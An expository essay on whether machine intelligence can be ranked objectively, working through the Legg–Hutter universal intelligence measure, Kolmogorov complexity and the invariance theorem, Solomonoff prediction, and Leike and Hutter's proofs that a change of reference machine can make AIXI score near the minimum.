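# Whether superintelligence can be defined objectively, and what it means to call one AI system the best

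## What would make a ranking of intelligence objective?

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains that matter. In the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence, the word sometimes means the best possible agent, where an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them. Both definitions depend on a ranking of minds or machines, as does the everyday claim that one AI system is better than another. People can observe only how well each system does in particular situations, so to rank systems they have to decide which situations to look at and how much each one counts. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether this decision can be avoided, or at least made in a way that everybody would have to accept.

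Which of two agents ranks first can depend on how much weight each environment gets. Suppose that agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the first environment has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, A's average is 0.3 + 0.6w and B's is 0.6 − 0.1w. A therefore ranks first only if w is more than 3/7, or about 43 percent. With equal weights, A wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If the second environment counts twice as much as the first, B wins by 0.57 to 0.50. The scores are undisputed and the same in both cases, so measuring them more carefully would not settle which agent ranks first.

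### The choices behind a ranking

Most formal work on the question uses the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent is a rule, also called a policy, that gives an action for every history of actions, observations and rewards.

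*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) builds the best-known formal definition of machine intelligence on this framework and illustrates it with a guessing game. The player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed. A right guess earns both coins and a wrong one earns nothing. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing two earns 25. If each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, two becomes the better guess because it is right 64 percent of the time. The value of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The scores of A and B above are values in this sense.

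A player who keeps count and switches guesses when the coins look biased will do well with either pair, despite some early losses. Legg and Hutter want to capture this kind of adaptability. Their informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", leaves several decisions unstated.

Someone has to choose which environments are in the range. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does well only if the range contains little besides chess. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate (with one restriction on rewards). Because there are infinitely many of these, equal weights cannot add up to one, so some environments must count for more than others. Testers of human intelligence have the same problem on a smaller scale. Legg and Hutter point out that one IQ test may emphasize logical puzzles and another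 language, depending on the testers' culture and their theory of intelligence.

A ranking also has to weigh early rewards against late ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with an agent that explores for 80 rounds, earning only 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that, so which agent is better depends on how long one is prepared to wait. Legg and Hutter avoid a separate rule for discounting late rewards by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. They acknowledge that this builds the preference between early and late rewards into the environments, so somebody still has to choose it.

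Some definitions of intelligence also consider how efficiently a system uses time and computing power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, wrote of the optimal use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter reject this requirement, arguing that a rat that learned and solved problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. Their position is reasonable, but it is a choice about how to define intelligence, and that choice matters whenever one system gets its higher score by running for longer.

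Finally, an agent's score depends partly on how the agent is connected to the test. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a rat that learns quickly can still do badly on a test that uses lights. An AI model takes a test through its harness, the software that handles its prompts, memory and tools, and a poor harness can lower a good model's score.

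### Four things that "objective" can mean

Legg and Hutter call their measure of intelligence "objective" because, they say, it doesn't depend on subjective criteria. On the same page, they concede that a technical choice in the measure can change the relative intelligence of two agents. Whether these statements contradict each other depends on what "objective" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

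The most demanding standard is that a ranking be *choice-free*, meaning that the facts alone determine it, as they determine whether 17 is prime.

A ranking can also be *robust*, meaning that it involves a choice but every admissible option gives the same order. An agent C that scored 0.95 and 0.7 would beat both A and B under any weights. But robustness depends on which weights are admissible. If only weights between 0.5 and 0.9 for the first environment are admissible, then A also beats B robustly, and whoever set those limits has in effect picked the winner.

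A ranking may be *relative* to a stated standard. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are facts, and it makes no sense to ask which is the passenger's real speed. Similarly, it is a fact that A ranks above B at equal weights, and anyone can check it, including people who think equal weights are a foolish choice.

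A ranking may also be *conventional*, resting on a standard that people share, like the metre. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) suggest that everyone agree on the computer on which the theory measures simplicity. It would be a "Schelling point", a machine that people choose because each expects the others to choose it too. Such a convention makes results comparable, but it does not show that a group with a different convention is mistaken.

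The claims that people want to call objective also differ greatly in what they require. The claim that one system is better than another usually rests on a finite list of tests. If one system is ahead on every test, the claim may well be robust. Otherwise, it can still be true relative to stated weights for the tests. The claim that a machine is better than humans at nearly everything requires a list of domains and some idea of what exceptions "nearly" allows, though the weights wouldn't matter if the machine had a large enough lead across the whole list.

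The best possible agent must do at least as well as every other possible agent. No agent can do this in every environment, because if two environments reward opposite first moves, no agent can do as well as possible in both. Defining a best possible agent therefore usually requires averaging its performance across environments, with weights that are hard to dispute. The usual proposal is to give more weight to simpler environments.

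### Measuring simplicity

The theory takes its measure of simplicity from computing. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory and a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate all the others. Given another machine's code number and input, it produces the same output that machine would. Programming languages such as Python are universal in the same way, if we ignore memory limits. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that there are infinitely many universal machines, one for each way of encoding the other machines' instructions.

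We can choose one of these machines as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on that machine. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros. The string is a trillion bits long, but a very short program can print it by looping, so its K is small. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to go around. There are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits. This limit is the same on every reference machine, but which strings can be compressed that much depends on the machine.

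The invariance theorem limits how far two machines can disagree about that. Take two reference machines U and V. Because V is universal, there is a program q that makes V behave like U, in other words an interpreter. If p is the shortest program for some string on U, then q followed by p produces the same string on V. The complexity on V is thus at most the complexity on U plus the length of q. An interpreter in the other direction gives the same kind of limit the other way round. What makes this a theorem worth having is that the interpreter has a fixed length, whatever the string. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) give the example of LISP and Python: a single constant bounds the difference between the two languages for all strings at once. (The machines must accept an interpreter as a prefix of this sort. A machine that reads its programs only as long runs of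 1s can be universal and still fall outside the theorem.)

The size of the constant depends on which machines are compared. Andrey Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, supposed that "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, according to a remark quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). But unreasonable machines are easy to build. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes adding one rule to an ordinary universal machine so that a certain very short program prints a long string of the designer's choice. A million random bits, with a complexity of about a million on the ordinary machine, can then have a complexity of two or three on the modified one. The theorem still holds because an interpreter for the modified machine has to contain the million bits, which makes the constant huge.

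Sterkenburg points out that the difference per bit between two fixed machines shrinks to nothing as the strings get longer, but that the difference on a fixed string can be anything, depending on which machines one then picks.

This explains why papers disagree about the theorem. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* treats Kolmogorov complexity as absolute and objective, while *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) holds that the reference machine remains an arbitrary choice. Both views are defensible. If two strings differ in complexity by more than the combined length of the two interpreters, both machines rank them in the same order, so the order is robust among machines with short interpreters. For example, the trillion zeros are simpler than a trillion typical coin tosses on all such machines. When the difference is smaller, which string is simpler may depend on the machine.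 Ebtekar and colleagues go further and observe that any set of weights amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the favoured items the shortest names.

### Why prediction survives a change of machine

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using such a measure for prediction. He needed a prior, a set of weights that hypotheses have before any evidence comes in. His prior gives each string the probability that a reference machine, fed random bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, prints output that begins with that string. The machine reads a particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024, and each additional bit of length halves the chance. Strings with short programs therefore get most of the weight, and a string's weight is roughly 2^−K.

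Legg and Hutter take their example from intelligence tests, where a test-taker might have to say which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule "twice the position" gives 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position, fits the same four numbers but gives 58. If the plain rule took 20 bits to write and the polynomial took 60, the plain rule would start with about a trillion times the polynomial's weight. In a language with a one-word name for that polynomial, the polynomial could start with more weight.

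Prediction still works in a bad programming language. Suppose a program generates a sequence of bits without any randomness, and a predictor has to guess each next bit. At each step, the predictor considers the programs that agree with the sequence so far and guesses the bit with the greater total weight behind it. When the guess is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong bit and is eliminated. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after n errors at most 2^−n is left. The shortest program for the true sequence is never eliminated, and its weight is 2^−K, where K is the sequence's complexity. The number of errors therefore cannot exceed K, however long the sequence is.

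Changing the reference machine raises K, and with it the limit on errors, by at most the length of an interpreter. For a sequence of complexity 500, the limit is 500 errors in infinitely many guesses. On another machine with a 300-bit interpreter, it is at most 800. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that compression and prediction work, in this sense, for any choice of universal machine. Hutter proved a similar guarantee for random sources in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. If the probabilities are computable and a predictor who knew them would make only finitely many errors, Solomonoff's method also makes only finitely many.

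Even with this protection, two predictors with different machines can still disagree at any given moment, and Sterkenburg stresses that on some sequences their predictions never converge. The protection also covers only sequences that a program could generate. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an incomputable sequence, built to defeat the predictor, on which every guess is wrong, although either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. They doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally. A more practical problem is that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. Its defenders reply that computable approximations exist, and they respond to the worry about the choice of machine by saying that different priors converge as data come in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they cannot use both replies because, as Sterkenburg explains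 the argument, two computable approximations need not converge with each other.

Even where the guarantee holds in full, it depends on the predictor seeing the next bit whether or not its last guess was right. A predictor with a bad prior therefore makes some errors, and the evidence then corrects it. But an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so an agent that never tries something may never learn that it should have. Leike and Hutter argue that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, an agent that Hutter designed around a prior like Solomonoff's.

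The choice of machine affects a comparison of agents more than it affects prediction. A few extra bits of complexity raise the limit on a predictor's errors by only a few, but in a weighted average of scores each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and 300 bits divide it by about 10^90. One bit is enough to reverse the order of agents A and B. If the two environments start with equal weights, A is ahead. On a machine where the first environment takes one more bit to describe and the second takes the same as before, the weights become one third and two thirds, which puts B ahead.

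## How does the Legg–Hutter measure single out a most intelligent agent?

The Legg–Hutter measure scores each agent by a weighted sum of the value it achieves in each computable environment, and the most intelligent agent is the one with the highest score. Legg and Hutter built the measure by translating their verbal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into mathematics phrase by phrase.

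### From the verbal definition to a formula

The Legg–Hutter measure formalizes "achieving goals" as the agent's value. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment supplies the rewards. Chess with a reward for winning is therefore a different environment from chess with a reward for losing.

Legg and Hutter include in the "wide range" every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. Tossing a coin qualifies, since a program can calculate the chance of heads even though it can't predict the next toss. They also consider allowing every possible rule for generating observations and rewards, but reject this because many such rules have no finite description, so nobody could use them in a test, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything.

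The remaining part is the weight. An environment μ with Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) has the weight 2^−K(μ). If V(π, μ) is the value of agent π in environment μ, the agent's score, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. On the kind of reference machine that Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. Scores therefore lie between 0 and 1.

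In the earlier example, agent A has values of 0.9 and 0.3 in two environments, and agent B has 0.5 and 0.6. If these were the only environments, and their programs were 3 and 5 bits long, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. A would score 0.9/8 + 0.3/32, or about 0.122, and B would score about 0.081.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has to guess, and they think a measure of intelligence should on average reward agents that guess in this way. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" Each "yes" earns the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to that one. A player who hadn't noticed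 the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the more intelligent answer, and their weights tend to give the same result, because a rule with a deadly exception at round thirteen usually takes more bits to write than the same rule without it.

The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how difficult it is. An extremely complex environment would get very little weight even if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

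*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects basing the mathematical definition on Occam's razor, which determines the formula's weights.

### How much simple environments count

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to several simple agents. The first acts at random. The second keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, and takes the most promising action 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. It should do better than the random agent in almost every environment, but it can't learn to do well in one that rewards it for doing the opposite of its previous action, because its table doesn't record that action. A third agent with a longer table can learn to alternate.

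The third agent does badly on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each round and climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the round after a climb earns 16 times the resting reward. The third agent looks only one reward ahead, so it will mostly stay at the bottom, while a fourth agent that looks two rewards ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter expect the score to rise with each of these improvements. That is plausible, but they don't calculate any scores. A longer table also takes longer to fill, which could reduce the third agent's reward in environments where the short table was enough.

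They also rank the chess computer Deep Blue below the second agent, which has the short table. Deep Blue's value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a tiny weight because chess takes many bits to describe.

Some critics think the measure gives too much weight to simple environments. Alexander (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. His paper, *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proposes a way to compare agents without such weights. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) also notes that the simplest problems get a very high weight.

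Alexander gives no proof for the figure of 100 bits, and it doesn't follow from the halving of the weights alone, because each extra bit also allows up to twice as many programs. If all the environments of exactly n bits had a combined weight of about 1/(n(n + 1)), those above 100 bits would have about 1 percent of the total, and Alexander would be right. If the combined weight fell more slowly, they would have more, and how fast it falls depends on the reference machine. But some version of his complaint must hold on every machine. Because the weights add up to no more than 1, some finite list of environments always determines an agent's score to within 0.01, and infinitely many others share the remaining weight.

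A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, too few to write down the rules of chess in any common programming language, let alone a simulation of a hospital or a company. The domains that matter most to people would therefore hardly affect the score, though they could still affect the ranking. If two agents did equally well in all the simple environments, their performance in the complex ones would determine which ranked higher, even if the scores differed only in the fortieth decimal place.

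### Why AIXI comes first

Suppose a lottery picks an environment with a probability equal to its weight and puts the agent in it without telling the agent which one it is. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the lottery sometimes picks nothing and the agent earns nothing.) The agent's expected reward is the chance of each environment times the agent's value there, added up over all environments, which is exactly its Legg–Hutter score. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, use this fact to rewrite the score as the agent's value in a single environment, the mixture ξ. The most intelligent agent is then the one that does best in ξ.

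AIXI is defined as an agent that does best in ξ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains how it chooses an action. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its past observations and rewards in response to its past actions, and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ. It then works through all possible futures up to the end of its life, assuming it will also choose its later actions optimally, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It learns by discarding programs that its experience has contradicted.

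To see what being best in ξ involves, suppose again that there are only two environments, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. The first gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first move is "left", the second gives a reward of 1 if it is "right", and neither gives any other reward. If the agent can't tell them apart, AIXI goes left and scores 0.125. An agent that always went right would score 0.031, even though it would beat AIXI in the second environment. If AIXI saw something before its move that could only happen in the second environment, it would rule out the first and go right.

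AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent by construction. Legg and Hutter are open about this: they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect the equations for AIXI. So AIXI's first place can't count as independent evidence that the measure is right, or that AIXI is intelligent. There is also a condition on it, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) spells out: AIXI gets the maximum score if it and the measure share the same reference machine. (Even then it may share first place, because Leike and Hutter point out that two actions can be equally good, so that more than one policy fits the definition.)

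Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K, and even if K were known, searching through all possible futures would be infeasible. AIXI serves to mark the top of the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still describes a continuum of machine intelligence whose endpoint, "Universal AI", is well understood in theory.

### What Legg and Hutter claimed

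In 2007 Legg and Hutter claimed that their measure was formal, objective, universal and unbiased. It is formal because it is an equation. They called it universal because it is not anthropocentric. It applies to anything that takes in observations and acts, regardless of how it works inside. They accept that an enormous look-up table of prepared answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough.

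Legg and Hutter were also prepared for humans to score poorly on their measure. Much of the human brain specializes in processing information from the senses, so they didn't know whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent outperforms humans at anything people care about.

Legg and Hutter argue that their measure is unbiased because it is based on computation. All the models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so computation seems to be a fundamental concept and not the product of a particular culture. They argue that weighting environments by Kolmogorov complexity therefore avoids defining intelligence relative to a culture or species. However, the weights depend on program length, and the models are equivalent only in what their programs can compute.

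Legg and Hutter explained in 2006 that their measure is objective in the sense that it doesn't need a panel of judges to decide whether a machine is intelligent. The Turing test needs one because the machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Avoiding judges is a real advantage, since once someone has fixed the reference machine, an agent's score is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the ranking is objective only relative to the chosen reference machine.

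Hutter repeated the claim in 2012, calling the measure formal, broad, objective and universal. He added that AIXI could be called the most intelligent agent because it maximizes this measure. He considered Bayesian statistics incomplete because it leaves the choice of prior open, whereas he called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined". Yet his definition allows "any reasonable U", where U is the reference machine, and choosing U amounts to choosing the prior. AIXI, like Bayesian statistics, is therefore completely defined only once someone has chosen a prior.

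### How a few bits can reverse a ranking

Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can alter the relative intelligence of two agents. They added that the change alters the weights by no more than a constant factor, which "affords us some protection".

The constant factor comes from the invariance theorem. If the interpreters between two machines are c bits long, switching machines can't change any weight by more than a factor of 2^c. If every weight changed by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. For example, if every program is three bits longer on a new machine, the environments of A and B take 6 and 8 bits instead of 3 and 5. Both scores fall to an eighth of what they were, and A stays ahead.

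But the theorem only limits how much an environment's description length can change, and the change can differ between environments. On another machine the first environment might take 6 bits and the second 4. The weights are then 1/64 and 1/16, so A scores 0.033 and B scores 0.045. B is now the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed. In the left-or-right example, the same change of machine makes going right the best policy, so AIXI becomes a different agent.

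In this case, a change of three bits for one environment and one bit for the other changed the ratio of their weights from 4:1 to 1:4. If the interpreters in each direction were 20 bits long, which would be remarkably short, the ratio between two weights could change by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion.

Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between two of these would in practice make little difference to highly intelligent agents that can cope with many kinds of environment. In 2006 they warned that the switch could be significant for agents less complex than the reference machine, but in 2007 they wrote that the order of their simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the formula into a practical test, repeats the 2006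 warning but adds that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score high on any reference machine if they can train on sample environments before the test.

This expectation is partly right, because an agent that gets close to the maximum in every environment with much weight on either machine will score high on both. But the ranking of two such agents can still change with the machine. For example, one agent might have values of 0.99 and 0.95 in the two environments, and another 0.95 and 0.99. Both score more than 95 percent of the maximum whether the programs take 3 and 5 bits or 6 and 4, but their order reverses. So even if Legg and Hutter are right about the scores of highly intelligent agents, which agent is most intelligent could still depend on the machine.

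The expectation also assumes that a powerful agent remains powerful when the reference machine changes. This assumption can fail for AIXI, whose own prior comes from a reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI with a badly chosen universal prior may never learn to act optimally, however much experience it gets.

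## Can a change of reference machine turn the best agent into the worst?

A change of reference machine can take AIXI from first place to within a thousandth of the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter proved this in the 2015 paper that ruled out an invariance theorem for AIXI. Ten years earlier, Hutter had written that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, reworks the proofs and says they seriously challenge this claim.

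### Adding an environment to a prior

The proofs start from the definition of a universal prior, which must give every computable environment a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The weights 2^−K meet these conditions, but so do many others. In their first lemma, Leike and Hutter make a new universal prior from an existing one by multiplying all its weights by the same positive fraction and giving the freed weight to any single computable environment. The result is still a universal prior because every weight is still positive and the total has not increased.

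If we divide every weight in the prior by 1,024 and give the remaining 1,023/1,024 to a third environment, the weights of the two earlier environments fall from 1/8 and 1/32 to 1/8,192 and 1/32,768. Both weights are still positive, and their ratio is still 4 to 1, but the third environment now determines almost all of every agent's score.

Changing the prior in this way amounts to changing the reference machine. For sequence prediction, an earlier proof showed that universal priors of this kind are exactly the ones that universal machines produce. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) builds on that proof and shows that any mixture of such priors is also such a prior.

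The change would do a predictor little harm, but an agent can lose almost all its reward. Dividing a sequence's weight by 1,024 has the same effect as making its shortest program ten bits longer, so the limit on the predictor's errors rises by only ten.

### Heaven and hell

Leike and Hutter use the lemma to design a measure on which AIXI fails. They take AIXI with some reference machine and look at its first action, say "left". They define an environment in which going left in the first round leads to hell, where the reward is always 0, and any other first action leads to heaven, where the reward is always 1. Although no program can compute AIXI, a very short program can run this environment, because it only has to contain the one action that leads to hell.

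We now divide all the old weights by 1,024 and give the rest to the heaven-and-hell environment. AIXI goes left and earns nothing there. Even if it earned the maximum in every other environment, it would score 1/1,024, or about 0.001. An agent that goes right scores at least 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999, even if it earns nothing elsewhere. An agent that tosses a fair coin for its first move scores about 0.5, which is at least 500 times AIXI's score.

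(Leike and Hutter let environments pay up to 1 in every round, count later rewards for less, and scale the total to lie between 0 and 1. Under Legg and Hutter's original rule, heaven could pay a single reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, and the argument would be the same.)

AIXI still uses its old prior, under which going left was the best first move. Only the measure has changed, and it now tests little more than an agent's first move. No agent with a fixed first move can score between 0.001 and 0.999 on it.

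The proof depends only on AIXI's first move, so it also works against any other agent whose first move is fixed. An agent that chooses at random is safer, but if there are two possible actions, it must take one of them at least half the time, so there is a machine on which it scores no more than about 0.5. Therefore, no agent comes first on every universal machine.

### When every policy ties

In the heaven-and-hell case, the measure and AIXI use different machines. Leike and Hutter also consider what happens when AIXI uses a bad reference machine. Their first example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that has a lifetime of m rounds and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

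Suppose there are two actions, left and right. The new machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each round. If the bit for a round is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one, and if it is 0, the machine leaves the action alone. It runs the rest of the program as the old machine would, using the resulting actions.

In the earlier left-or-right example, an environment with weight 1/8 rewarded going left and one with weight 1/32 rewarded going right, so AIXI went left. With a lifetime of one round, the key is one bit long and each environment splits into two versions with half the weight. Going left is now rewarded in the unswapped version of the first environment (1/16) and the swapped version of the second (1/64). Going right is rewarded in the other two versions, which have the same weights. Either move therefore scores 5/64, or about 0.078.

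The same is true of longer lifetimes. All keys are equally likely, so whatever the agent does, the actions that reach the environment are like a series of coin tosses. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI could do anything, depending on how it breaks ties. On a measure that uses this machine, AIXI ties for first place with an agent that acts at random and one that never does anything.

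Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits. It also has to be rebuilt for each lifetime, because if the agent lives one round longer than the key, its last action reaches the environment unaltered and can matter again.

### The untested threat

The second example, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's old mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever does anything else, the reward is zero from then on. They give this environment most of the weight and leave a small share for ξ, which by the lemma is enough to make the new prior universal.

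Suppose that the punishing environment starts with 1,024 times the weight of ξ, and that AIXI expects an average reward of 0.05 from doing nothing. AIXI then assigns a probability of 1,024/1,025 to earning zero forever if it tries something else. Even if the remaining possibility offered the maximum reward, the expected average reward from trying something else would be less than 0.001. AIXI expects about fifty times as much from doing nothing, so it does nothing.

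As long as AIXI does nothing, experience can't correct this mistake, because the punishing environment and ξ give the same probability to everything it could observe. The odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however long AIXI lives. AIXI would have to act differently to find out whether the threat was real, and it won't do so unless the reward it expects from doing nothing falls to about 0.001.

A participant in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, imagined an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid". Its owners could try to stop it by withholding reward. But if the threshold were low enough, this might never work, because an occasional accidental reward, perhaps from a cosmic ray hitting the hardware, could keep the agent's expected reward above the threshold.

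Another participant thought the agent was behaving sensibly, because anyone almost certain that one wrong move meant eternal punishment would be right to avoid that move. This is a fair defence of how AIXI reasons from its prior, and it means the fault lies in the prior. However, the definition of AIXI allows this prior, because it only requires the prior to be universal.

Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to a task at which AIXI should excel. The agent predicts the next bit of a sequence and earns 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. A policy that gets one bit in three right earns an average reward of 1/3, well above the threshold, so a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow it. AIXI then does worse than random guessing, which gets half the bits right.

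AIXI fails even though it learns to predict the results of its own actions. In time it can foresee that its next guess will earn nothing, but it makes the guess anyway because it expects the alternative to be worse. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at this task if it maximizes only the next reward, because hell then doesn't deter it.

The same problem arises when an agent chooses among slot machines with different average payouts. A dogmatic prior can keep it playing any machine that pays something on average, however much better the others are.

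### Stupid AIXIs and a clever agent that does nothing

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to prove a more general result. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI perform almost exactly as that policy would in every environment. Later rewards have less weight, so they pick a round after which the remaining rewards add almost nothing to the total. Events can unfold in only finitely many ways before that round, and in each of them the policy has some positive expected reward under ξ. Leike and Hutter set the threshold below the smallest of these expected rewards, so AIXI copies the policy until that round. Whatever it does afterwards hardly affects its value.

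They use this to show, in their words, that "some AIXIs are stupid". AIXI has an opposite, an agent that earns as little reward as possible in ξ and so gets the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score. (The score can't be exactly zero, because some environments give every agent some reward.) No program can compute this agent's whole policy, but a program can contain a finite list of its early moves, and those determine almost all of the score. With a dogmatic prior for that list, AIXI makes the same moves. A long enough list therefore brings AIXI's score on the original machine arbitrarily close to the minimum.

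Conversely, for every computable policy, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter point out that this is true even of a policy of doing nothing. If the measure uses the dogmatic prior for a policy, AIXI with the same prior gets the highest score by definition. AIXI then behaves almost exactly like the policy, so the policy's score must be almost as high.

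An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for doing nothing is therefore the most intelligent agent on one machine, and it can do very badly on another. Leike and Hutter call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", but they also describe AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence. The second description is more accurate, because an agent's score is a fact once someone has chosen the machine. The proofs rule out a ranking that is robust across all universal machines. Pareto optimality doesn't single out AIXI as the best agent either, since Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal.

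Genewein and colleagues nevertheless call AIXI's universal prior "not an arbitrary choice" and say that it is mathematically motivated from first principles. First principles may well support giving more weight to simpler environments, but the lemma shows that they don't determine which environments count as simple, and AIXI's behaviour can depend entirely on that.

### How contrived are these machines?

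Leike and Hutter designed these machines to make the agent perform badly, and an ordinary programming language might never do so. Several participants in the discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suspected this. One suggested that an unmodified language such as C++ should avoid the problem, but admitted that nobody knew. Leike and Hutter's proofs can't settle the question, because they show that bad machines exist but not how common they are.

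One could judge how contrived a machine is by the length of the interpreters between it and an ordinary machine. A long interpreter would suggest that someone had built a lot of special material into one of the two. Leike and Hutter give upper limits for these lengths in both directions. They do not give figures for the heaven-and-hell machine, so those in the last row of the table are derived from their construction. The symbol ε stands for the threshold in the dogmatic case and the share of weight that the old environments keep in the heaven-and-hell case.

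| Bad machine | Extra bits needed to run old programs on it | What its description on the old machine has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m, the agent's lifetime in rounds | the number m |
| Dogmatic | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | the policy and ε |
| Heaven and hell (derived) | log₂(1/ε), or 10 if ε = 1/1,024 | the first action that leads to hell, and ε |

Each description on the old machine also includes an interpreter for the old machine itself and a fixed amount of connecting code.

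The table makes the indifference machine look contrived. An agent that runs for a million rounds needs a million-bit key, so every old program becomes a million bits longer. A rule against long interpreters would exclude the machine if the rule covered both directions. The interpreter in the other direction is short, because a program needs only about 20 bits to specify the number one million.

The dogmatic machine that makes AIXI do nothing is much less contrived than the one that makes it as stupid as possible. "Do nothing" is a very short policy, and a threshold of 1/1,024 adds only 10 bits to old programs. The second machine is likely to be far longer, because its description has to list the worst moves for many possible histories. Those moves also earn so little that the threshold has to be tiny, and each halving of the threshold adds another bit to old programs.

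The heaven-and-hell machine starts by reading up to ten bits of a program. If all ten are 0, it runs the rest exactly as the old machine would, so every old program still works with ten zeros added to the front. If it reads a 1, it stops reading and runs the heaven-and-hell environment. Ten random bits are all 0 with probability 1/1,024, so the old environments keep 1/1,024 of their former weight, and heaven and hell get the remaining 1,023/1,024.

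This is also nearly the whole description that the old machine needs. A programmer with an interpreter for the old machine would only need to add a rule for counting zeros and a rule that gives a reward of 0 forever after "left" and 1 forever after any other action. With two possible actions, there are two such machines, one for each action that could lead to hell. AIXI scores at most 0.001 on one and at least 0.999 on the other, although their descriptions differ only in that action.

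(If the measure counts only the shortest program for each environment, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, the heaven-and-hell environment gets a weight of 1/2, because its shortest program is a single 1. AIXI then still scores at most 0.001 on the bad machine, while an agent that goes right scores at least 0.5.)

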